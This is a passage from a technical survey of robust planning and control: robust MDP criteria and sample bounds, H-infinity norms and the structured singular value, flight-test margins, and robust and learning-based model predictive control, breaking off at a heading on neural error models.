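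(1 - λ) × return(π, nominal model) + λ × (lowest return of π over the set)

In the example, the policy works fast until λ reaches 0.60. This criterion needs no belief over models, and the worst-case term still provides a floor. But the same policy has to do well on two kernels, and one Bellman equation can't track both returns. An engineer can instead mix the nominal and worst-case averages inside the equation at every step. That problem is easy to solve, but it is ordinary robust planning with an uncertainty set shrunk towards the nominal model. An engineer can also maximize the nominal return among policies whose worst-case return stays above a fixed floor.

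**Bayesian sets.** A confidence region has to contain the plant's whole next-state distribution, but the Bellman equation uses only one number from it, the average of V over next states. Given the data, the engineer can draw possible distributions p from her belief and use a low quantile of that average:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × (quantile at level δ/S of the average of V under p) ]

Under the decision maker's belief, V is a lower bound on the true value in all S states with probability at least 1 - δ. For one state and action with 50 possible next states, using a 95 percent region for the whole distribution lowers the average next-state value by about 8.1 standard errors, while using the 5 percent quantile lowers it by only 1.6.

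The guarantee depends on the belief, so if every model in the belief has a rigid beam, the quantile doesn't protect against a beam that bends. The computation also grows with the number of states. With 1,000 states and δ = 0.05, the planner needs the 0.005 percent quantile and must take about 20,000 draws per state and action to expect one below it.

**Conditional value at risk.** CVaR at level α is the average of the worst share α of outcomes. For a random return Z,

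CVaR = max over c of [ c - E[max(c - Z, 0)]/α ]

In the table, Z is the return of a policy on a model drawn from the belief, and α is 0.2. CVaR favours the slow action because, unlike the percentile, it depends on how bad the worst cases are.

Z can also be the discounted reward of a single run on the simulator. The criterion then guards against bad luck and some model error, because the CVaR of a run equals its lowest expected reward over all models that make no sequence of events more than 1/α times as likely as the simulator does. With α = 0.05, the probability of a sequence of slips can grow by a factor of at most 20 over the whole run, while a rectangular set allows a new deviation at every step. For a fixed c, the engineer can plan with ordinary dynamic programming if the state also includes the reward collected so far. As with a Kullback-Leibler ball, events that are impossible in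 the simulator remain impossible.

### Samples needed to learn a robust policy

Often the nominal model is itself an estimate from samples, for instance from a simulator that can generate transitions but can't list their probabilities. To come within ε of the best return with S states and A actions, an ordinary planner needs about SA/((1 - γ)³ε²) samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, worked out the corresponding number for a robust planner. With a total variation set of radius σ in each state and action, it is

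SA / ((1 - γ)² × max(1 - γ, σ) × ε²)

"The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model" shows that, when the uncertainty set is a total-variation ball of radius σ, finding an ε-optimal robust policy takes about SA / ((1−γ)² max{1−γ, σ} ε²) samples, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and γ is the discount factor. It also proves that no algorithm can do better, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier upper bounds grew with the square of the number of states. When σ is at most 1−γ, the bound matches the one for an ordinary Markov decision process, SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²). At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the robust planner needs about a tenth as many samples as the ordinary one.

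The robust problem is easier to learn because nature can always move a probability σ to the worst state, so part of the robot's future is the same whatever state it is in. The robust returns of two states can differ by at most 1/(1 - γ(1 - σ)), which is 9.2 here, compared with 100 for ordinary returns. Smaller differences take fewer samples to estimate to a given error, but an error of ε = 1 is a larger share of 9.2 than of 100. To get within 1 percent of the largest possible difference in each case, the robust planner would need about 12 times as many samples as the ordinary one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) concludes that robust learning with total variation sets is at least as easy as ordinary learning, which is true when both must reach the same ε.

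Chi-square sets limit the sum of (p(s') - q(s'))²/q(s') over next states, where q is the nominal distribution. At a radius of 1, Shi and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows with 1/(1 - γ)⁴, so at γ = 0.99 it is about 100 times the number for an ordinary MDP, apart from constants. Rare events cause this increase. If the simulator gives a fall a probability of 0.01 percent, the worst kernel in the set gives it about 1 percent, enough to halve a return at γ = 0.99. As in the slip example, an event missing from the samples is also missing from the worst kernel, so the planner needs thousands of samples per state and action to see one fall. In a total variation set, the worst kernel can make falls likely regardless of the simulator's estimate, so the exact value of a tiny probability matters much less.

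All these counts refer to samples from the nominal model. Drawing more samples brings the policy closer to the best robust policy for the chosen uncertainty set, but it doesn't reduce the difference between the simulator and the plant.

More recent work studies the long-run average reward, which suits machines that run continuously and needs no discount factor. Most earlier sample bounds for this criterion assume that the system mixes well under every policy, for instance that it can always get from any state to any other. Lu and colleagues assume only the weaker condition that some policy connects the states that matter, and their results are the first sample bounds of this kind for s-rectangular sets. For total variation and Wasserstein sets, the nominal model doesn't have to meet even that condition, because any positive radius lets nature connect the states.

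Their bound for learning a policy is SA × D²/(p²ε²), up to logarithms, where D measures how much the starting state matters in the long run and p is the smallest nonzero transition probability in the nominal model. With D = 20 and p = 0.001, that is 4 × 10⁸/ε² samples for each state and action. For total variation sets, they cite a 2026 bound by Yang and others that doesn't contain p. At a radius of 0.1 it comes to about 60/ε², but it requires a stronger condition on the system. Both are upper bounds, so the difference may come more from the proofs than from the difficulty of the problem. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, the error shrank in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of samples, as the theory predicts.

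The average reward can't distinguish between policies for the fast and slow machine unless someone repairs it. Without repair, the machine eventually breaks for good, so every policy has a long-run average reward of zero.

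## Robust control theory: H-infinity norms and the structured singular value

A planner that stores a value for every state can't handle a six-joint robot arm. Control engineers use robust control theory for such machines. It requires a linear nominal model, but it covers continuous states, dynamics missing from the model, and errors that depend on the past. Most of its guarantees concern stability, meaning that deviations die out, rather than cumulative reward.

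### An optimal controller with no margin

Engineers traditionally use two margins to measure how much error a feedback loop tolerates. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the loop's gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that would destabilize it. If the actuator in the scalar example delivers m times the commanded correction, the controller u = -0.5x multiplies the simulated deviation by 1 - 0.5m per step, so the loop is stable for m between 0 and 4. Its phase margin is about 75 degrees.

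For a known linear model and exact measurements, the controller that minimizes a sum of squared deviations and squared control effort keeps the system stable even if its gains fall by almost half or grow without limit, and its phase margin is at least 60 degrees. Real sensors are noisy, so engineers add a Kalman filter, which runs the nominal model alongside the plant and corrects the model's state with each measurement. The combination, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, is optimal if the model and the noise statistics are exact. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margins.

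He proves this with an unstable system that has two states, one input and one noisy measurement. The designer chooses a weight q on deviations, and the random disturbances have intensity σ relative to the measurement noise. The loop is unstable if the actuator's gain rises above its nominal value by a fraction 1/(df) or more, where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). With q = σ = 1, a rise of 5.6 percent destabilizes the loop, and so does a drop of about 8 percent. With q = σ = 10,000, a rise of 0.01 percent destabilizes it.

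The filter predicts the state using the nominal gain, so an error in the gain corrupts the estimate. An aggressive controller reacts strongly to the wrong estimate. Doyle remarks that designers often raised q and σ on purpose because folklore held that this made a loop less sensitive. He also notes that the margins can vanish for plants that are stable on their own.

### The H-infinity norm and the small-gain theorem

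LQG control minimizes an average cost under an assumed kind of noise. The H-infinity norm instead measures the worst response to any input signal. To apply it to model error, an engineer splits the plant into a known and an unknown part. In the scalar example, the plant under the controller u = -0.5x becomes

known part: x' = 0.5x + w

unknown part: w = δx, with δ = 0.2

The known part turns the signal w into the deviation x, and the unknown part turns x back into w. Engineers call such a loop a feedback interconnection.

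A signal's size is the square root of its energy, which is the sum of its squares over time. The H-infinity norm of a stable linear system is the largest ratio of output size to input size when the system starts from rest. It equals the system's largest amplification of a sine wave at any frequency. Here the norm is 2 because the system amplifies a constant w the most, moving x to 2w. A w that changes sign at every step produces an x only 0.67 times as large as w.

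The small-gain theorem guarantees stability if the norms of the two parts multiply to less than 1. For the scalar loop, the proof takes three steps:

1. Over the first T steps, the size of x is at most c + 2 × (size of w), where c is the size that x would have without model error. Starting from x = 1, c is 1.15.
2. The unknown part makes w at most |δ| times the size of x, so the size of x is at most c + 2|δ| × (size of x).
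3. If |δ| < 0.5, solving for the size of x gives at most c/(1 - 2|δ|).

The bound doesn't depend on T, so x has finite total energy and must go to zero. The theorem therefore guarantees stability for every parameter error with |δ| < 0.5. The upper limit is exact because the closed-loop factor 0.5 + δ reaches 1 at δ = 0.5, but the lower limit is conservative because the loop stays stable down to δ = -1.5.

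The proof uses only the limit on the unknown part's amplification, so it would also work if δ changed at every step or if w depended on past values of x. If only the size of the error is known, the condition can't be improved. NASA's *Robust Synthesis With DK Iteration* (2025), a workshop lecture, states in the converse half of the theorem that if the known part's norm exceeds 1, some stable error with a norm below 1 destabilizes the loop.

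A controller with a larger margin against one kind of error can have a smaller margin against another. The controller u = -x has a norm of 1 from w to x, so it tolerates errors in the plant's factor up to 1, twice as much as u = -0.5x. But it stays stable only for actuator gains up to 2 times nominal, compared with 4 times for u = -0.5x.

Model error usually depends on frequency, as it did for the omitted delay. In one of NASA's examples, each actuator's gain can be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.33 and its lag from 0.022 to 0.22 seconds, while the nominal model has a gain of 1 and no lag. For slow commands the model is wrong by at most 33 percent. For fast ones a lagging actuator barely responds, so the error approaches 100 percent. Engineers describe this error with a weight, a filter whose gain at each frequency is at least the largest error there. The unknown part is then the weight times a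 block Δ with norm at most 1. The small-gain condition requires the closed loop's gain times the weight to be below 1 at every frequency, so a controller can be aggressive only at frequencies where the model is accurate. The slower controller for the flexible beam satisfies the same requirement.

### Stability and performance

Stability alone is a weak guarantee. With δ = 0.49, the scalar loop is stable, but the deviation shrinks by only 1 percent per step. The return from x = 1 is 3.2, compared with 18.1 in the simulator. A constant outside push moves x by 100 times the size of the push, instead of twice its size.

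The proof's limit on the size of x gives a lower bound on the return. For |δ| up to 0.2, the size of x is at most 1.15/0.6 = 1.92. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the discounted sum of |x| is then at most 1.92/√(1 - γ²) = 6.2, so the return is at least 13.8. The plant's actual return is 17.0, and the Wasserstein lower bound was only 10.9.

Engineers usually ask instead for a limit on how much outside disturbances are amplified under every error in the set. They can check this limit with a stability test, described by NASA, that connects the deviation back to the disturbance through a fictitious error block. The amplification is below g for every allowed error exactly when the loop stays stable for every combination of an allowed error and a fictitious block of norm up to 1/g. In the scalar example, stability requires 0.5 + 0.2 + 1/g < 1, so the largest possible amplification is 1/0.3 ≈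 3.33.

The performance test therefore always involves at least two blocks, one real and one fictitious, and the small-gain theorem handles two separate blocks badly.

### Several errors at once

Suppose that in a machine with two actuators, an error signal at actuator 1 passes through the loop and changes the command to actuator 2 by 4 times as much, while an error signal at actuator 2 changes the command to actuator 1 by a quarter as much. If each actuator's error is a fraction of its command, δ₁ or δ₂, a signal that goes around the loop returns multiplied by 4 × 0.25 × δ₁δ₂ = δ₁δ₂. The loop stays stable with errors of almost 100 percent in both actuators, because this product is then still less than 1.

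The small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for actuator errors below 25 percent, because the largest gain in the loop is 4. The theorem treats both errors as a single block, which may contain a cross-connection that the physical machine doesn't have, where actuator 1's error depends on the command to actuator 2. A cross-connection of 25 percent closes a loop with gain 0.25 × 4 = 1.

Doyle proposed the structured singular value, written μ, in 1982 to remove this conservatism. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define it for a matrix M that holds the known part's responses at one frequency:

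μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest allowed Δ for which I - MΔ is singular)

The size of a block is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A Δ is allowed if it has the right structure, which here means one entry for each actuator and no cross-connections. When I - MΔ is singular, a signal can circulate in the loop without any input. If no allowed Δ makes I - MΔ singular, μ is 0. In the example, μ is 1, while the largest singular value of M is 4. If the nominal loop is stable and μ is below 1 at every frequency, the loop is stable for all allowed errors up to size 1.

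The structure also allows one unknown number to appear in several places, which Packard and Doyle call a repeated scalar block. An engineer can use one for a mass or friction coefficient that affects several parts of the motion. Rectangular planning, by contrast, had to treat the crate's single friction coefficient as two independent numbers.

Engineers compute μ between two bounds:

max over Q of ρ(QM) = μ(M) ≤ min over D of σ̄(DMD⁻¹)

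Here ρ is the largest absolute eigenvalue, σ̄ is the largest singular value, and Q ranges over allowed blocks that preserve length. D rescales the signals of each block, which is equivalent to changing their units. In the example, measuring the signals at actuator 1 in units a quarter as large makes both gains 1, so σ̄ falls from 4 to 1 and equals μ. Finding the best D is a convex problem, so computers can solve it reliably. Finding the best Q is not convex, so a search may stop before reaching the best Q, but any Q it finds still gives a lower bound. The upper bound guarantees stability, and the search for the lower bound also produces a specific error that destabilizes the loop.

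Treating a physical parameter as a complex number adds conservatism. Suppose a spring with 1 percent of critical damping has an uncertain stiffness. No constant stiffness error smaller than 100 percent can make it unstable, but a complex error has a phase, and one of 2 percent can act as negative damping that cancels the real damping. Restricting the parameters to real numbers avoids this but makes the computation harder. Braatz, Young and colleagues proved in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* that computing μ is NP-hard if any of the blocks are real. Fu proved in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an upper bound within a fixed factor of the real μ, or even within a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation* (1998) extends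 NP-hardness to purely complex blocks. These are worst-case results, and according to NASA, the two bounds are close in most engineering problems.

### Designing a controller with D-K iteration

To design a controller K with the smallest peak μ, engineers replace μ with its upper bound and alternate between two steps:

1. Hold D fixed and find the K that minimizes the H-infinity norm of the rescaled loop, which is a standard problem.
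2. Hold K fixed, find the best D at each frequency on a grid, and fit a filter to the results.

Designers start D-K iteration with no rescaling and stop when the peak no longer falls. The method is not guaranteed to reach even a local minimum, which NASA calls its most serious limitation, but NASA also reports that it works well on many engineering problems. It works best with fewer than 10 full blocks and fewer than three repeated blocks.

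NASA's controller design for a flexible rocket, done on a model, not a flown vehicle, shows why ordinary stability margins aren't enough. The rocket is unstable and bends at about one cycle per second, close to the frequencies the controller needs to use. The performance weight requires tracking errors below 1 percent for slow commands and allows the loop to amplify fast ones by at most a factor of 2. A second weight limits control effort at high frequency.

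An H-infinity design for the nominal model met these weights, with a weighted norm of 0.86 against a limit of 1. Its gain margin ran from 0.56 to 2.37 and its phase margin was 35 degrees. It also tolerated larger simultaneous changes of gain and phase than a classical design. But the controller cancelled the bending, which requires knowing the bending frequency precisely. When NASA let that frequency vary by 3 percent, the analysis guaranteed stability only for errors of up to about 2.3 percent, or 76 percent of the range.

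D-K iteration with the same weights and the 3 percent error lowered the peak μ from 1.107 to 0.983 in five rounds. Because the peak is below 1, the controller meets the performance weights for every frequency in the range. Its stability guarantee extends 2.5 times further than the modelled range, but its performance guarantee extends only about 2 percent further. The classical controller was guaranteed stable for 16 times the range, so an engineer who cared only about stability under this error would have kept it. The H-infinity and D-K controllers were also designed for performance.

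A peak above 1 still gives a guarantee, though a weaker one. For an idealized manufacturing process with five coupled actuators, 12 rounds of D-K iteration reduced the peak from 22 to 1.91. A result in Packard and Doyle then implies that the weighted amplification stays below 1.91 for errors up to 1/1.91, or 52 percent, of the modelled size. The resulting controller had 80 internal states, although the nominal model had none. NASA reduced the controller to 5 states with similar performance.

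### Margins measured in flight

The X-29A, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, let engineers compare predicted stability margins with flight measurements. Its roll and yaw control connects several feedback signals to both the ailerons and the rudder, so varying one loop at a time can miss a dangerous combination of changes. *Flight-Determined Stability Analysis of Multiple-Input-Multiple-Output Control Systems* (Burken, 1992) describes tests in which a computer on the ground sent sine-wave commands to the aircraft, sweeping from 40 down to 0.1 radians per second. Engineers used the recorded responses to compute the loop's distance from instability at each frequency. They repeated this at Mach 0.7 and 30,000 feet with the gain from roll rate to aileron at 80, 100 and 120 percent of its normal value.

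Burken compared the measured distances with two model predictions, one using unscaled singular values and one using structured singular values. He warns that the unscaled values can make a robust controller look unsatisfactory, and concludes that the flight data support the technique as a measure of robustness. The measured margin doesn't depend on a simulator, because the data come from the complete aircraft, and nobody has to fly it to the edge of instability. But the margin applies only to the flight condition and loop gains of that test.

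*Robust Flutter Margins of an F/A-18 Aircraft from Aeroelastic Flight Data* (Lind and Brenner, 1997) used μ to predict flutter, a destructive oscillation in which airflow feeds the bending of the wings. It treated dynamic pressure, which rises with speed, as one of the unknown blocks, so that μ gives the pressure at which the worst allowed model becomes unstable. *Incorporating Flight Data into a Robust Aeroelastic Model* (Lind and Brenner, 1998) derived the model-error blocks from the differences between flight data and the theoretical model. The robust margins indicated that flutter might lie closer to the F/A-18's permitted flight conditions than the standard analysis had estimated, which served as a warning for flight testing.

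### The H-infinity game

The H-infinity norm is also the answer to a game like the one between the controller and nature in a robust Markov decision process. Nature chooses the disturbance w at each step to make the deviations large, but pays g² for each unit of the disturbance's energy. For the controller u = -0.5x in the simulator, the game's Bellman equation is

V(x) = x² + max over w of [ V(0.5x + w) - g²w² ]

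Trying V(x) = Px² shows that a finite solution exists exactly when g is at least 2, the H-infinity norm. For smaller g, the disturbance can add more to the total than the penalty on its energy subtracts, so the total grows without limit. At g = 2, P is 2 and the worst-case disturbance is w = 0.5x. This has the same effect as a parameter error of δ = 0.5, at which the loop loses stability.

To design a controller, the engineer adds a minimum over u and lowers g until no finite solution exists. The penalty on the disturbance plays the same role as β and λ in the dual forms for Kullback-Leibler and Wasserstein balls. In those forms, the radius determines the penalty separately in each state, and nature's budget renews at each step. In the H-infinity game, one penalty applies to the whole run, so nature can concentrate the disturbance at the time when it does the most harm.

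For a linear plant with quadratic costs, V stays quadratic, and solving the game means solving a matrix equation whose size grows with the number of state variables. For a nonlinear plant, V can have any shape, which brings back the problem of continuous state spaces.

### Neural networks in the loop

The same approach can certify a neural network controller on a linear plant if the engineer puts the network's neurons in the unknown block and replaces each neuron's known function with a simple inequality. For a neuron that outputs w = tanh(v), the output always lies between 0 and v, so it satisfies the quadratic constraint w(v - w) ≥ 0.

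In the scalar example, suppose the controller is a single neuron, u = -0.5 tanh(x). For deviations up to 1, tanh(x) lies between 0.76x and x, so the simulator multiplies the deviation by a factor between 0.50 and 0.62 per step, and the loop is stable from any start in that range. It tolerates parameter errors up to 0.38, compared with 0.5 for the linear controller. No certificate can cover all deviations, because tanh(x) never exceeds 1 in magnitude. On the plant, with its factor of 1.2, a deviation above about 2.46 grows forever.

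With many neurons, a computer searches for a quadratic function of the state that decreases at every step for all neuron outputs that satisfy the constraints. The search is convex, but its central matrix has one row per state and one per neuron, so a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons requires more than 500 rows even for a pendulum with four states. Most published certificates of this kind are for pendulums and simplified vehicles with a handful of states and small networks.

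Larger networks have to rely on training instead. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) train a controller against a second network that disturbs the system. The controller is trained to minimize the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared disturbance, and the adversary is trained to maximize it. A larger disturbance therefore benefits the adversary only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared disturbance. Without such a limit, an adversary tends to disturb the system so strongly that the controller can't learn.

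Lee and Lee state that this gives no formal H-infinity guarantee, because the ratio is measured against one trained adversary, not the worst possible disturbance. Their runs also start from a small random deviation, whereas the H-infinity norm assumes a start from rest. If the adversary in the scalar example applies w = cx, the ratio of summed x² to summed w² is 1/c², so the objective as written rewards an adversary for doing almost nothing. Their implementation adds 1 to both totals for numerical stability, which also removes that incentive in this example.

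The tests used two simulated pendulums, with 20 training runs per method. On a double pendulum under a constant sideways force of 4, within the range of 5 allowed in training, the controller fell in 8 percent of trials, while the main comparison methods fell in 54 to 100 percent. At a force of 6 it fell in 78 percent, compared with 87 to 100 percent for the others. It did worse than most of them when the upper link was twice as heavy and the lower link half as heavy as in training. On a single pendulum it had no clear advantage, and without any force its average cost was 1.91, compared with 0.59 for an adversary without the ratio. A constant force is also milder than a disturbance chosen to do the most harm, so these tests don't measure an H-infinity norm.

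## Robust model predictive control with a learned model

Engineers can use H-infinity and μ analysis to prove that a loop stays stable, but neither method handles hard limits well, such as a motor's maximum torque or a wall that a drone must not cross. At every control step, model predictive control (MPC) uses the nominal model to find the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, subject to such limits. It applies the first action, measures the new state and plans again.

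If the model is wrong, the plant can break a limit even when the plan satisfies all of them. Suppose the deviation in the scalar example must stay between -1 and 1, and the machine is most productive close to 1. In the simulator, a deviation of 1 stays at 1 without correction, so ordinary MPC plans to hold it there. But on the plant, the next deviation is 1.2, which is outside the limit.

### A tube around the plan

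Robust MPC keeps the plan far enough from each limit that the plant can't cross it. The standard construction, tube MPC, has five steps:

1. Bound the model error. The plant is x' = x + u + w, where w = 0.2x, so w is at most 0.2 as long as the deviation is within its limit.
2. Add feedback. If z is the planned deviation and v the planned action, the controller applies u = v - 0.5(x - z). The distance from the plan, e = x - z, then follows e' = 0.5e + w.
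3. Find the tube. If e is at most 0.4, the next e is at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4. The plant therefore never leaves a band of half-width 0.4 around the plan, which is called an invariant tube.
4. Tighten the limits. The planned deviation must stay within 1 - 0.4 = 0.6. The feedback can use up to 0.2 of the action, so an action limit of 0.5 leaves 0.3 for the plan.
5. Add a terminal set. The plan must end in a set of states where a simple, known controller can keep it forever without breaking the tightened limits. Here, v = -0.5z does this from any planned deviation up to 0.6.

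In general, the smallest invariant tube is an infinite sum, which *Adaptive MPC for Iterative Tasks* (2018) writes out for linear systems. Each term is the error set after the feedback has acted on it for one more step than in the previous term. In the example, the sum is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + … = 0.4. Halving the error bound to 0.1 halves the tube to 0.2, so the plan can go up to 0.8.

The margin of 0.4 is just large enough for this plant. With the plan held at 0.6, the plant's deviation rises towards 1 but never passes it. If the plant's factor were 1.3, however, the error could reach 0.3, and a plant starting at 0.6 would pass the limit on the third step. No permitted plan would then start within 0.4 of the measured state, so the optimization would have no solution.

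The tube guarantees that the limits hold, but its guarantee on the return is weaker. With the earlier reward 1 - |x| and a plan at zero, it implies only that the reward is at least 0.6 per step. The actual plant would get almost 1, because its error shrinks along with the deviation.

### Why a plan always exists

A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose its controller plans only one second ahead and a wall is 30 metres away. Driving on is a valid plan because the car covers only 20 metres in that second, but a second later no valid plan exists. A controller is recursively feasible if a solution at one step guarantees a solution at every later step. *Robust Model Predictive Control with Adjustable Uncertainty Sets* (2018) points out that this property isn't automatic and that choosing an invariant terminal set provides it. For the car, every plan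 would have to end at a standstill or with enough room left to stop.

For tube MPC, the proof constructs the next plan from the present one:

1. The present plan starts within 0.4 of the measured state, obeys the tightened limits and ends in the terminal set.
2. After one step, the plant is still within 0.4 of the plan's second state, so a new plan can start there.
3. The rest of the old plan already obeys the tightened limits.
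4. The terminal controller supplies one more action at the end, and the planned state stays in the terminal set.

The optimizer may find a better plan, but this one is always available. The argument repeats at every step, so the plant never breaks a limit. Deviations therefore never exceed 1, which justifies using the error bound, since it holds only in that range.

### Learning performance inside a fixed safety model

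*Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) uses two models. The optimizer checks the constraints with a linear model that has a fixed error bound, and predicts the cost with a learned model. It applies the same candidate actions to both. Since the safety proof doesn't depend on the cost, a bad learned model can lead to a poor plan but not an unsafe one.

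In their version, each plan starts at the measured state, so the tube begins with zero width. In the scalar example, its half-width would be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 over the first three steps. The limit on the state predicted three steps ahead is then 0.65. One control step later, that same time step is two steps ahead and its limit is 0.7. The error in between can move the prediction by at most 0.05, so the old plan still satisfies the limit.

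Using the learned model for the limits as well can make the worst case larger if nobody has verified the learned correction. Suppose the true error and the learned correction can each be anywhere between -0.2 and 0.2. They can then differ by 0.4, which would double the half-width of the tube to 0.8.

Aswani and colleagues prove that if the data explore the system well enough and the learned model can represent the true error, the controller's actions converge to those of an MPC controller that knows the plant. But the controller that knows the plant still has the same tightened limits, so in the scalar example the limits on the planned deviation stay at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65 for the first three steps, however much the method learns.

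The method assumes that the fixed bound covers the error at every permitted state and action. In a simulation of a jet-engine compressor, Aswani and colleagues derived the bound from the simulated plant's equations, which aren't available for a physical machine, and added a "subjectively-chosen" safety margin.

They also tested the controller on a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers), with a learner updating the linear model's coefficients during flight. The drone overshot its targets less than it did with linear MPC, and it coped with the disturbed air close to the ground. They then deliberately made the learner unstable, and the controller still kept the drone from crashing. This directly tests the separation between safety and performance, but they don't give the number of flights or test what happens when the fixed bound is wrong.

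In a single room with ordinary heating and cooling equipment, the same method learned how much heat came from people, appliances and the sun. It used up to 30 percent less energy than the room's existing thermostat control on warm days and up to 70 percent less on cooler ones. Because the comparison was with a thermostat, part of the saving may come from planning ahead rather than from learning.

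The safety model can also supervise a separately trained controller. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) checks each action that a learned controller proposes. It applies the action if a safe plan can start with it, and otherwise changes the action as little as necessary. In the scalar example with a deviation of 0.5, a proposed action of 0.4 would bring the model to 0.9, and an error of 0.2 could take the plant to 1.1. The method would reduce the action to 0.3.

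### Set-membership learning

To narrow the tube, an engineer has to use data to reduce the error bound. In set-membership learning, she starts with a range for each unknown parameter and removes the values that contradict the measurements.

Suppose she knows that the plant has the form x' = (1 + θ)x + u + d, where θ is between -0.2 and 0.2 and d is a disturbance of magnitude at most 0.02. The total error is then at most 0.22, and the tube has a half-width of 0.44. At x = 1 she applies u = -0.5 and measures a next deviation of 0.7, so θ + d = 0.2 and θ must be at least 0.18. If she centres the model on 1.19 and raises the feedback gain so that errors still halve at each step, the error bound falls to 0.03 and the half-width to 0.06. The plan can then go up to 0.94 instead of 0.56.

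She would have learned much less from a measurement at x = 0.1. It would give 0.1θ + d = 0.02, which rules out only negative values of θ. A controller that keeps the deviation near zero therefore produces data that barely narrow the range of θ.

*Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) proves that the planning problem stays feasible as long as the parameter set never grows. A smaller set means a narrower tube, so the rest of the old plan remains feasible. *Adaptive MPC for Autonomous Lane Keeping* (2018) shows that a terminal set computed for an earlier, larger parameter set stays valid, so the car doesn't need to recompute it while driving. The paper's feasibility proof covers roads of constant curvature. *Adaptive MPC under Time Varying Uncertainty* (2019) has a similar theorem, in which new data never enlarge the parameter set forecast for a given future step.

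The proofs don't cover the engineer's changes to the centre of the model and the feedback gain in the example, and the old plan may not be feasible for the new problem. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026) and *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) state that nobody can guarantee feasibility in advance after such a change. Their controllers therefore keep the previous model and gain as a backup, for which the shrunken parameter set is still safe.

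Set-membership learning assumes that the equations have the right form and that the bound on the pushes is correct. A single violation can permanently exclude the true parameter value. Suppose the true θ is 0.2 and a push of -0.1 occurs at x = 1. The measurement then implies that θ is between 0.08 and 0.12. Another measurement at x = 1 would contradict this range and leave no possible values, which would reveal the problem. But measurements near x = 0.1 can be consistent with the wrong range, so a controller that keeps x small could run for a long time with a tube that is too narrow.

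*Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning* (2026) applies the idea to cost as well as limits by bounding the largest total future cost over all models in the learned set. This makes it the closest of these methods to a robust Markov decision process.

### Gaussian-process error models

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. An engineer can fit one to the recorded differences between model and plant to get a predicted error and a standard deviation for every state and action. The standard deviation is small near the recorded data and large elsewhere, so the tube can be narrow around states the machine has already visited, and the engineer does not have to choose one bound for all states.

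Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, keep the known physics model and learn only the effects it omits, such as friction that depends on speed. Each limit must hold with a chosen probability, which determines how many standard deviations of margin the controller keeps from that limit. In a simulation of an underwater vehicle, they allowed each limit a 2.28 percent chance of violation, which gives a margin of two standard deviations. The controller started with no data and learned during the run. A linear MPC controller without learning broke the pitch limit at both changes of target, and the learning controller stayed within it better.

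The 2.28 percent chance of a violation applies to one limit at one time step. If a plan stayed at the tightened limit for 100 steps and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be about 90 percent. Hewing and colleagues also treat the predicted states as normally distributed, which is not exactly true after a nonlinear step. They describe this as giving up strict guarantees to gain speed.

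They needed the speed for their hardware test, in which remote-controlled miniature race cars had to replan every 20 milliseconds. The time to compute a standard deviation grows with the square of the number of data points, so they replaced the data with a few representative points along the previous plan. Going from 300 points to 10, for example, would make that computation about 900 times faster. They report that the cars drove faster and more safely than with the nominal controller.

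Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, prove a much stronger guarantee, which is that all limits hold at all times with probability at least 1 - δ. The proof relies on confidence intervals that are correct for every state and action at once. Each interval extends β standard deviations to either side of the prediction, where

β = B + 4λ√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

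Here λ is the size of the measurement noise, and γₙ is the most information the measurements could give about the error. B is an upper bound on the error function's norm, which is large for functions that vary quickly.

The planner starts from the measured state and computes an ellipsoid containing every possible next state, then another containing every state reachable from the first, and so on. The last ellipsoid must lie inside a safe region where a known backup controller works. If the optimizer finds no new plan, the machine follows the rest of the old one and then switches to the backup controller, a fallback that the method uses in place of recursive feasibility.

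B is the weak point because no finite set of measurements determines it. If B is too small, the intervals are too narrow, and exploration can take the machine into states where the intervals are wrong. Contact can violate the assumption altogether, because the norm of a function with a jump is infinite. If the error includes a jump, such as the crate's sudden change from sticking to sliding, no value of B is large enough.

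Koller and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated pendulum, but the test doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. They set β to 2 because the theoretical value can be too conservative. They also took the safe region from the pendulum's true dynamics, which an engineer with a real pendulum wouldn't know. The most useful result is that a four-step horizon gave the best exploration, while at five steps the ellipsoids had grown so large that the controller became too cautious.

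The source of the training data matters as much as the amount. *Exploiting Differential Flatness for Efficient Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes tests of a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, with Gaussian processes trained only in simulation. The drone replanned 50 times a second and respected its constraint, but it followed its path less accurately than in simulation, as did the controllers used for comparison. A Gaussian process trained on simulated data can learn how the planner's model differs from the simulator, but its standard deviations do not account for how the simulator differs from the drone.

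### Neural error models and conformal bounds

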